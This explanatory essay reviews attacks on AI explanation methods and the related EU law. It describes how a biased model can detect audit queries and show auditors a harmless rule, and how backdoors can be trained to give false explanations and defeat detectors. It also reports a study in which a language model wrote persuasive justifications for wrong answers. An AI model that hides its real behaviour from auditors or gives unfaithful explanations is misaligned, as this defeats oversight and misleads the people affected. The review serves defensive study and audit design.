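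Every attack described above was a research experiment, not a recorded crime. The experiments on commercial services come closest to practice. Shokri and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used explanation software commercially on high-stakes data, but they wrote this several years ago. They also cite a 2008 study in which researchers detected individuals in real aggregated genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health without using AI explanations.

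A lack of recorded cases would offer little reassurance, because the office might not notice an attack. Someone who has a claimant's report and knows the rule can work out her figures on his own computer, and the office would see nothing unusual. Membership inference does require an explanation for each person the attacker wants to check, but these requests may look like ordinary claims.

### Differential privacy and its cost

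Differential privacy gives the people in the training data a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more randomness and better protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the whole process of producing a counterfactual meets this standard, then in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members

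attacker's accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2

This limits the attacker to 55% when ε is 0.1 and to 82% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the limit is above 99%, so the formula guarantees almost no protection.

Liu and colleagues tried differentially private training against their own attack on CIFAR-100, using heat maps from one explanation method:

| ε | Accuracy lost by the model (percentage points) | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Attacker's accuracy |
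|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 5.0% | 78% |
| 200,000 | 11 | 0.2% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 100 | 35 | 0.1% | 51% |

All three values of ε are far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, yet the attack almost stopped working. The evidence of protection is therefore limited to this attack, and another attack might do better. Even at the weakest setting, the heat maps became less informative than a simple filter that marks the edges in a picture without using the model. With a smaller model of benefit claims, the explanations might lose less information, but an office would have to test that.

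Differentially private training protects the training records in any explanation calculated only from the finished model. It does not cover data that the explanation program uses separately, such as the records from which CCHVAE learned to generate realistic applicants. It also does not prevent the SHAP inversion, because the claimant's current form was not a training record. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training can also move the decision boundary and leave people with more demanding advice.

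### Changing the explanation itself

Operators can instead alter what they release, but they have to protect every output. Liu and colleagues tested MemGuard, which adds noise to a model's confidence scores to confuse membership inference but leaves the heat maps unchanged. Their attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. MemGuard did give some protection, roughly halving the share of members the attack found, to between 2.3% and 2.6%.

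*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) alters the explanations directly by adding noise matched to how sensitive an explanation is, clipping extreme values, and masking parts of the attribution. Across 15 explanation methods, this reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The paper traces the leakage to properties such as a few unusually large gradients, so clipping can remove much of the signal without changing the rest of the explanation.

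This trade-off is much better than the one differential privacy offered in the CIFAR-100 test, but it lacks differential privacy's guarantee. The experiments used only images. Oksuz and colleagues also caution more generally that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who doesn't adapt. An attacker could adapt by, for instance, averaging several noisy explanations of the same case.

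A defence against membership inference may also do little to protect the person whose decision the office is explaining. If the office clipped SHAP values at 0.5, the claimant's report would show 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. The attacker could tell only that her discrepancy is at least 300 euros, but could still recover the five changes and two years exactly.

Rounding has similar limits. If the office rounded to the nearest half point, the report would show 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. An attacker who knows the rule could still place her discrepancy between 350 and 450 euros. Because the other entries are whole numbers, he would also know that she made five or six changes and has been in the job for two or three years.

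An explanation in words can hide more personal data than one in numbers. If a claimant is told, "Your income discrepancy raised your score the most, and your time in the job lowered it," someone else who reads this learns little beyond the fact that her discrepancy and her time in the job are both above average. The claimant still learns which records to check first, but not how far she is from the threshold.

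### Protecting the report

Oksuz and colleagues recommend that operators treat explanation reports themselves as sensitive data by checking who may open a stored report, encrypting it, deleting it after a set time and logging who has read it. The review lists these ordinary security measures as proposals that nobody has tested against these attacks. But they are the only defence here that protects the claimant's figures without making her explanation vaguer or less accurate.

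Access logs and deletion work only while the office controls every copy. Once the claimant shares her report, the office can't log who reads it or delete it. The office could give her the full figures in a secure portal, warn her that they can reveal what she wrote on the form, and offer a version in words for her to show other people.

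## Can explanations be falsified or made to mislead people?

SHAP values can leak a claimant's figures only because they are accurate. Explanations can also be deliberately falsified, and researchers have done this in experiments with LIME, SHAP, gradients and heat maps, sometimes without changing any of the model's decisions. There is less evidence on how people react. In a 2026 study, participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations a little less than right answers overall, but slightly more on hard questions.

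### A biased model that passes the check

Suppose a company wants to sell the imaginary benefit office a model that flags every claimant born abroad and nobody else. Before buying it, the office runs LIME on a few hundred claims to check whether birthplace affects the model's decisions. LIME's altered copies of a claim rarely look like claims a person would file. For a claimant with five changes and two years in her job, one copy might have 4.3 changes and 2.9 years, and another 5.8 changes and −0.2 years.

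Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this weakness into an attack. The company adds a harmless rule to the model, along with a detector that recognises artificial claims:

- If the claim looks real, the model uses the biased rule.
- If the claim looks artificial, the model uses the harmless rule.

The system applies the biased rule to real claimants, but LIME mostly measures the harmless rule. To build the detector, Slack and colleagues altered real records the way LIME or SHAP would, then trained a standard classifier to tell the altered records from the originals. SHAP's altered records mix a person's own values with typical values from other records, which can produce implausible combinations such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

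The researchers tested the attack on records of 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race for the defendants and communities, and only sex for the loan applicants. In one defendant's LIME explanation, race had a weight of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards, race had a weight of 0, and an irrelevant feature the researchers had invented had a weight of 0.42.

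The table shows how often the attack moved the importance away from race or sex, and how often the disguised model still made the same decision as the biased rule.

| Records | Race or sex hidden from LIME | Race or sex hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
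| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attacker could fool LIME without giving up any of the model's bias. Against SHAP, the detector misclassified some real records as artificial, so the harmless rule was applied to them. The provider would therefore have had to give up part of the bias to hide the rest. The attack also worked less well against SHAP when the harmless rule used two features instead of one. In that case, it kept race from being ranked as the most important feature for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities.

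An attack built for LIME did not work on SHAP, and attacks built for SHAP had mixed success on LIME, so an auditor can benefit from not announcing in advance which method they will use. Changing the settings of the expected method helps much less, because the attacks worked about equally well under several settings.

The biased rules in these tests were also extreme. If a model flags everyone born abroad and nobody else, the office can discover this by counting its decisions on real claims, since the bias has no effect unless it appears in those decisions. A milder bias would be harder to detect this way, but Slack and colleagues did not test one.

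The obvious fix is to make the artificial inputs more realistic, so that the detector has more trouble telling them from real ones. Baniecki and Biecek list more focused sampling of this kind among the known defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to counter the attack.

### Providers and outside attackers

Slack and colleagues assume the attacker is the provider, who has to let customers and regulators query the model and wants their approval. Aïvodji and colleagues had already warned in *Fairwashing* (2019) that explanations could make an unfair model's decisions look justified. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) describes another version, by Dimanov and colleagues, in which the provider retrains the model so that its predictions stay nearly the same but sex, race or skin colour receives a low score in the explanation.

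An outside attacker usually controls much less than a dishonest provider does, perhaps one input, some of the training data or a model that the office downloads. The attacker may also have a narrower aim, such as getting a single claim past an official. The office can defend itself by checking its inputs and where its model came from. Those checks do little against a dishonest provider, which controls the model, the explanation software and the wording of the letter. Such a provider may not need a clever attack, because it can simply write the letter to give a reason the model never used.

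| Attack | What the attacker changes | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harmless rule | The model | Still biased for real people | Looks fair |
| Altered input | One input | Stays the same | Changes |
| Backdoor that fools the explanation | The model, plus a trigger in the input | Stays the same | Shows what the attacker chose |
| Red-herring backdoor | The model, plus a trigger in the input | Changes to what the attacker chose | Points to something irrelevant |
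| Fully disguised backdoor | The model, plus a trigger in the input | Changes to what the attacker chose | Looks as it would have without the attack |

### Small changes to the input

A model's gradient, the slope of its output, can change sharply while the output barely moves. Take a model with one input and the output

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x). At x = 0 it is 11, which makes x look like a strong reason for a high output. At x = 0.00314 the slope is −9, although the output has risen by only about 0.003. Someone reading the two gradients would draw opposite conclusions about nearly identical inputs. The benefit office's linear rule has the same slope everywhere, but a large neural network can have many of these rapid changes in slope.

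Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in 2019. Their program finds the small change to a picture that would alter the explanation most, makes that change, and repeats, while keeping the picture close to the original and the predicted class the same. A similar attack works on influence functions. According to the survey, the basic problem is that the neural network itself is vulnerable to small changes, so a better explanation method might not solve it.

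An attacker may have reason to alter an AI system's explanation and leave its decision alone. If an official is going to investigate a flagged claim anyway, a fraudster would benefit from an explanation that sends the official to the wrong records. In medicine, a misleading explanation could cause a doctor to treat the wrong cause even when the diagnosis is correct.

Most of these attacks need access to the model's internals and many steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, present one that needs only the model's predictions and explanations, and that alters the picture in a single step. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog, and "cat" is its second choice. The attacker finds the cat picture that the classifier is most confident about and asks for its explanation. He then takes the colour values that counted most towards "cat" and blends them faintly into the dog picture at the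 same positions:

new value = (1 − α) × dog value + α × cat value

With α = 0.03, blending a dog value of 200 with a cat value of 100 gives 197. The table shows the results when the attacker blends in the top 20% of the values that counted towards "cat", using a version of SHAP for neural networks. The change is the total difference between the old and new explanations as a percentage of the old one. ViT-B16 is an image classifier with a different design from ResNet-18.

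| Classifier | Change from the attack | Change from random noise | Change in the classifier's confidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49% | 42% | 1.5 percentage points |
| ViT-B16 | 89% | 41% | 1.4 percentage points |

The attack is clearly effective on ViT-B16. On ResNet-18, random noise did almost as much damage as the attack, and when the attacker blended in only 1% of the values, noise changed the explanation more (15.1% against 11.5%). This means the explanations are fragile even when nobody is trying to distort them, but it also makes the attack less impressive.

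Pesce and colleagues used a similarity score to judge whether the changes were visible, rather than asking people. Their measure of how much the explanation changed also does not show whether a person would interpret the new heat map differently. A map could change by 49% through scattered noise and still highlight the dog's head. The experiments used only images, and changes to the figures on a benefit form would probably be easier to notice.

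### Backdoors that hide their own trace

Feature attributions often highlight a backdoor's trigger, but Noppel and colleagues showed that an attacker can train this clue away. Starting from a normal model, the attacker trains it further on a mixture of clean and triggered examples to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × difference from the target explanation

where λ sets how much the explanation matters compared with the prediction. For clean examples, the target is the explanation that the original model gave, so nothing looks unusual in ordinary use. For triggered examples, the attacker chooses the target. It can be a fixed pattern, a harmless part of the input, or the explanation that the original model would have given without the attack. A single model can contain several triggers, each with its own false explanation.

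Training on a gradient explanation requires the gradient of a gradient. In many neural networks this second derivative is zero, because the networks consist of straight pieces, so it can't guide the training. Noppel and colleagues therefore trained a smoothed version of the network and switched back to the original form afterwards. The attack worked on simple gradients and on two other common kinds of heat map.

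The most convincing false explanation depends on what the analyst expects to see. With images, keeping the original explanation is ideal. With an Android malware detector, that would be a mistake, because the explanation would still list a file's malicious features while the detector called the file harmless. The red-herring attack instead made the explanation highlight harmless features whatever the file contained. At the benefit office, a claim with the employer code that triggers the backdoor would pass, and the explanation would attribute the decision to a small income discrepancy.

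Full disguise also defeated methods that use explanations to detect backdoors, which is a problem for some of the detectors teams built in TrojAI. Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger without using attributions, so disguising the attributions should not be enough to defeat it.

This attacker needs far more control than the one in *EXIAA*. Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the training, as a company that trains models for others would, and they mention that an intruder could also replace a finished model. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence built around batch normalisation, a step in which a network rescales its internal values using averages stored during training. An office that buys a model could try a defence like this, but a provider who planted the backdoor on purpose would have no reason to use one.

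### More stable explanations

A simple defence is to average the explanations from several methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe an image attack that falsified one method's heat map but had much less effect on the average of three others. However, an attacker who expects averaging could target all the methods at once, and the methods often disagree even without an attack. Researchers debate whether to repair the explanation methods or train smoother models.

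*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) describes XSEC, a neural network that produces its explanation and its decision in the same steps. The network learns several typical patterns, called prototypes, for each class. Each prototype has a mask that selects a few features. For a new case, XSEC scores how similar the selected features are to each prototype, and these scores alone determine the class. To produce the explanation, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of that class, multiplies each mask by its score and adds the results.

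Suppose a version for the benefit office flags a claim, and two prototypes match best. One, with a score of 3, selects only the income discrepancy. The other, with a score of 2, selects both the discrepancy and the number of changes. The discrepancy then gets an importance of 3 + 2 = 5, the number of changes gets 2, and the years in the job get 0.

Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC on data about phishing websites, using an attack they adapted from 2019 work by Dombrowski and colleagues. They measured how similar each explanation was before and after the attack, on a scale where 1 means the features kept the same relative importance and 0 means the two explanations were unrelated. XSEC scored 0.754 and LIME scored 0.131. For both methods, the predicted class stayed the same in at least 99.5% of cases.

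However, LIME is a rather easy target. When the researchers ran it twice on the same phishing data without an attack, the two lists of the ten most important features shared only 56% of their entries on average. Some of the change under attack may therefore come from LIME's ordinary randomness. A method that always gives the same explanation for the same input would have been a fairer test.

XSEC's masks are also fixed after training, so every explanation combines the same few masks. This limits how much an attacker can change an explanation, but also how closely the explanation can fit an individual case. XSEC consistently did better than LIME and SHAP in tests of whether the highlighted features drove the predictions, so its stability does not seem to come from ignoring the details of each case.

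XSEC is more stable, but it wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites as phishing, compared with 3.1% for the best conventional network. The strongest attack also still made it choose the wrong class in 52% of cases. Shreekumar and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness against attackers who adapt to XSEC. They did not test the *EXIAA* attack. No architecture can stop a dishonest provider from showing auditors one model and using another.

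### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An attacker can also mislead the reader without changing the model. Language models make this easy because they can write a fluent justification for almost anything. Even without an attacker, a language model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker controls only the wording of an AI's explanation. For example, an attacker might hijack the software between a financial assistant and its users, and rewrite the reasons without changing the recommendation. The 205 participants, recruited from a US university and an online work platform, each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

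Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, wrote the explanations. For wrong answers, the researchers told it to assume that the answer was correct and to persuade the reader. They varied four things:

- **Reasoning:** for example step by step, by analogy, or by naming the most important factors
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or neither
- **Tone:** neutral, flattering or sympathetic
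- **Format:** plain text, or text with visual emphasis such as tables and bold type

Other language models checked that each explanation followed its assigned style, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones.

Their main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations − average trust in right answers with valid explanations

People who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means people trusted both equally, and a positive gap means they trusted the wrong answers more.

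Fan and colleagues emphasise that trust was nearly identical for wrong and right answers, averaging 4.53 and 4.59 on a seven-point scale. But these figures cover only the cases, about 65% of the total, in which participants said they based their rating on the explanation. Across all cases, the averages were about 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones. When participants relied on what they already knew, trust was 1.29 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The explanations therefore did not mislead everyone equally, though the overall difference of 0.38 points between wrong and right answers is still small.

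The type of question made a large difference:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physics and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
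| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

The pattern for difficulty makes sense, because people can't easily check an explanation when they don't know the subject. It is also worrying, because people most need help with hard questions. The differences between subjects are harder to interpret, because some subjects may have had harder questions and participants may have known more history than medicine.

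Explanations that sounded like a calm expert worked best. The largest gap, +0.91, came from step-by-step reasoning with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Flattery and sympathy generally reduced trust. Citations raised trust in nearly every subject, which is a concern because a language model can invent them. The exact ranking of styles is less reliable. Each of the 126 possible combinations had an average of only about 45 ratings of wrong answers, so the most extreme gaps are probably partly due to chance.

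### Who was most affected?

Younger participants and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24, compared with about −0.5 to −0.6 for those aged 25 to 64. It was −0.26 for people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma and −0.19 for those with some college education, compared with −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. The researchers recruited partly at a university, so many of the youngest participants were probably still students, and the age and education results may largely describe the same people. The gap was largest for people over 65, at −1.07, but there were only five of them.

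Fan and colleagues also describe people who strongly trusted AI at the start as especially vulnerable. These participants rated wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61 on average, but they rated right answers 5.78. The gap of −1.17 means they told the two apart better than most and gave higher ratings overall.

Trust fell slightly over the session, by about 0.005 points per question. The researchers report a much steeper fall, from 4.1 after one suspected attack to about 2 after ten in a row. But they counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a suspected attack. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row may just be sceptical, so the steeper fall does not show that the attacks wore down anyone's trust.

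People also may not act on the trust they report. Participants did not have to choose an answer, spend money or sign a form. Someone who rates an answer 5 might still check it before taking medicine, while someone who rates it 3 might follow it because they are in a hurry. The survey warned participants who left the page, and the researchers excluded those who did so more than five times. This kept people focused but discouraged them from checking a citation, which a careful user at home could do. Every answer came with some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted answers without one less.

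### Do ordinary explanations make people rely too much on AI?

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. To test whether explanations cause it, researchers need to compare the decisions of people who see only the advice with those of people who also see an explanation.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The result for sources seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding on citations. One likely reason is that a source helps only if it is trustworthy and the reader can open it, while an invented citation in a survey can only add authority.

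*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested people working with ordinary classifiers that were about as accurate as the people themselves. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, both correct and incorrect, and did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make its advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard, an explanation that made the suggested route easier to check reduced over-reliance. Explanations made little difference when people could easily solve the maze themselves, or when checking the explanation took as much work as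 the maze itself. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Most feature attributions do little to make an AI system's output easier to check. If a caseworker reads that the income discrepancy raised a claimant's score by 1.0, she still doesn't know whether the discrepancy is real. A link to the two payslips that don't match would let her find out in a minute. An explanation with that link would also be harder to falsify, because an attacker would need to alter the payslips too.

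### Designs that make people check

Designers can also change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by having 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. In one design, participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in a third they had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation.

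However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject these designs. The benefit office could require caseworkers to record their own view of a claim before they see the model's flag, but caseworkers with 50 claims to process might rush that step.

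Another design shows people an argument for each side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the arguments. The models could quote the text, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable facts.

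Debate could help against an attacker who controls only one of the explanations, since exposing the false one would help the opposing model's case. It would be much less useful if the attacker controlled both models or the tool that checks the quotations. The ingredient and maze experiments did not include an attacker either. Participants had to notice unintentional mistakes, which may be easier than spotting a false explanation written to survive a quick check.

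## Does a right to an explanation conflict with security?

European law entitles people to an explanation of many automated decisions, and it will soon require high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks. The conflict between these duties is limited because nobody has to give applicants the whole model. But the duties still conflict when the rule is simple, like the imaginary benefit office's, because a few accurate explanation letters can reveal all of it.

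### What the law requires, and when

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Article 15 also lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

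An organisation can't necessarily avoid these rules by having someone else make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the legal news site Mondaq explains. It is less clear whether the benefit office's flag would count, because it starts an investigation rather than settling the claim.

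The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, adds a separate right in *Article 86*. If a person believes a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide, points out that this includes decisions a human makes using AI output.

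Two other articles of the Act apply to the system itself. Article 13 requires it to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part, with an automatic system for awarding public aid as one of its two examples. According to the guide, the main threats are poisoning, evasion, model inversion and model extraction, and attackers usually extract a model by interacting with it. Explanations are part of that interaction, so an operator preparing for Article 15 should include them in its threat model.

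| Rule | Main requirement | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information for the person about an automated decision | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, with safeguards | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person of the system's role and the decision | Probably, but open to dispute |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency for the organisation using the system | No |
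| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No |

Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act were due to apply to credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change for reasons that include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

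It is uncertain whether people can already rely on Article 86. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The long delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment. Until a court settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

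### What a credit-scoring company must explain

The leading judgment on the GDPR right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had assessed a woman's credit. The company had told her, among other things, that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed that a trade secret protected anything further. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the decision to refuse her.

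An expert advising a Vienna court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. These disclosures would have made an audit easy, but they would also have given her the whole model and possibly other people's data.

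Under the Court of Justice's standard, a company must explain briefly and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that she can understand which data it used and how. The company cannot avoid this by saying that the system is too complicated. But a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not meet the standard, because most people could not use either to contest a decision.

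The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a readable letter that cites a factor the model never used would not comply. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between the good score it sent CK and the assessment behind the refusal.

The judges suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, the kind that revealed the benefit office's rule after three letters. The judges did not discuss the risk that a company could follow their suggestion and withhold its formula, yet still reveal the formula over a series of letters.

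### How courts weigh trade secrets

If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or if the explanation contains other people's data, the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests in each case and decides whether the applicant can see all, part or none of it. An applicant who sees none of it must still receive some other information. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

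This procedure lets the authority check an explanation without the model being published. The authority's staff can demand everything they need, and they have a duty of professional secrecy. In lawsuits over trade secrets, EU law also lets judges limit access to documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

A public body may find it harder to use the trade-secret argument. Legally, information is a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it commercial value, and the benefit office does not sell its rule. The office worries that people who know the rule will cheat. To withhold the rule for that reason, it would probably need a national law restricting the right of access, which the GDPR allows only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right.

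### The Dutch case for secrecy

The Dutch government used the argument about cheating to defend SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), which analysed personal data to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* describes the dispute. In 2017 the Ministry of Social Affairs decided to keep the risk models secret. The next year, the political party D66 drafted a motion calling for the algorithms to be published, or for a technical audit if publication was impossible. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary, strongly advised against the motion, warning that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour. D66 never put it to a vote.

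Her warning was reasonable, but AlgorithmWatch replies that many of the risk factors were already known or expected. If so, secrecy protected less than the government claimed. Secrecy also makes weak factors harder to challenge. Low water use, for example, might suggest fraud, but a frugal life, the use of rainwater or a broken meter can also cause it.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government had refused to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI inferred possible fraud, and that the judges were not persuaded that the government had to keep the workings of the risk model secret. According to a University of Antwerp case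 summary, the law also gave people too little insight into the risk indicators and the model.

The ruling concerned the legislation as a whole and the privacy of everyone whose data SyRI analysed, so it does not mean that a fraud office must publish every threshold. But it suggests that a general warning about cheating is not enough to justify secrecy. A government would have a stronger case if it showed which details would help a cheat and disclosed the rest.

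### Would the rule survive a leak?

Security engineers have long argued about secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to steal a military communication system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made the same point: "The enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this tradition to AI. The paper accepts that hiding a well-protected system can make an attacker's work harder, but warns that relying on secrecy as the main protection can give the operator a false sense of security.

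The benefit office can test itself this way by assuming that a cheat already knows the rule, s = 0.5a + 0.2b − 0.3c − 1. Suppose it checks the income discrepancy (a) against tax records and the years in the job (c) with the employer. The cheat can then lower only b, the number of changes to his claim, by not reporting them. Hiding all five changes would lower his score by 1.0. The office would still flag a claim that fell from 1.4 to 0.4, but one that fell from 0.8 to −0.2 would pass.

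If the office accepted whatever income people declared, the cheat could clear any claim. The office would then depend almost entirely on secrecy to stop cheating, and a single leaked letter could end that secrecy. The test also shows that, even if nothing leaks, the rule penalises people for reporting changes, which the office wants them to do.

The comparison with cryptography has limits. If someone steals an encryption key, the owner can replace it with a new random one. The office can't pick new weights at random, because they have to reflect how fraud occurs. If it trains another model on the same cases, it will probably get a similar rule. Every decision also reveals something about the office's rule, whereas a well-designed cipher reveals practically nothing about its key in ordinary use.

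These differences support both sides. The office cannot build a rule as strong as a good cipher, so it has more reason than a cryptographer to keep some details private. But a secret that leaks gradually and is hard to replace is unreliable, so I would treat it as an extra layer of protection that delays attacks.

Random checks are the part of fraud control most like a cryptographic key, because the office can keep each selection secret and draw a new one every month. Suppose it investigates 2% of unflagged claims each month, chosen by lottery. A cheat who knows the whole rule and files monthly would still have about a 22% chance of being investigated within a year. The drawback is that most of the people investigated this way will be honest.

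### When secrecy causes more mistakes

People still try to guess a rule that is kept secret, and bad guesses can make the decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when applicants act on a slightly wrong guess. It mentions a German campaign that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score.

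Suppose a lender's good borrowers have true scores of 600 or more. Any applicant can add up to 20 points through cosmetic changes, such as opening extra credit cards, and will do so if it secures the loan. The lender expects this and sets the cutoff at 620. If everyone knows the cutoff, every good borrower can reach it and no bad borrower can. The lender makes no mistakes, but good borrowers with true scores below 620 have to go to unnecessary trouble.

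Now suppose the bar is secret, and applicants estimate it from their friends' results. If they guess 622, those with true scores of 600 or 601 think it is out of reach and give up. If they guess 618, the damage is much greater. Someone at 605 raises her score to 618 and stops, while someone at 619 thinks he is already above the bar. The lender refuses both of them, along with every other good borrower below 620, so a two-point error affects borrowers across a range of 20 points.

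Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in errors the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a known rule

They prove that this price is positive whenever

share of applicants whose result changes > 2 × error rate with a known rule

When a lender keeps its rule secret, everyone whose result changes goes from approval to refusal. Some of these refusals are correct, because the lender would have wrongly approved the person under a known rule. But secrecy cannot correct more mistakes than the lender would have made with a known rule. If that error rate is 5%, secrecy can correct the results of at most 5% of applicants, so once it changes more than 10% of results, wrongful refusals must outnumber corrections.

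The researchers also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website. The simulated applicants learned from examples of other people's results and then altered details such as their available credit. When they had few examples, secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the lender's error rate. Even with 4,096 examples each, it added about 4 points.

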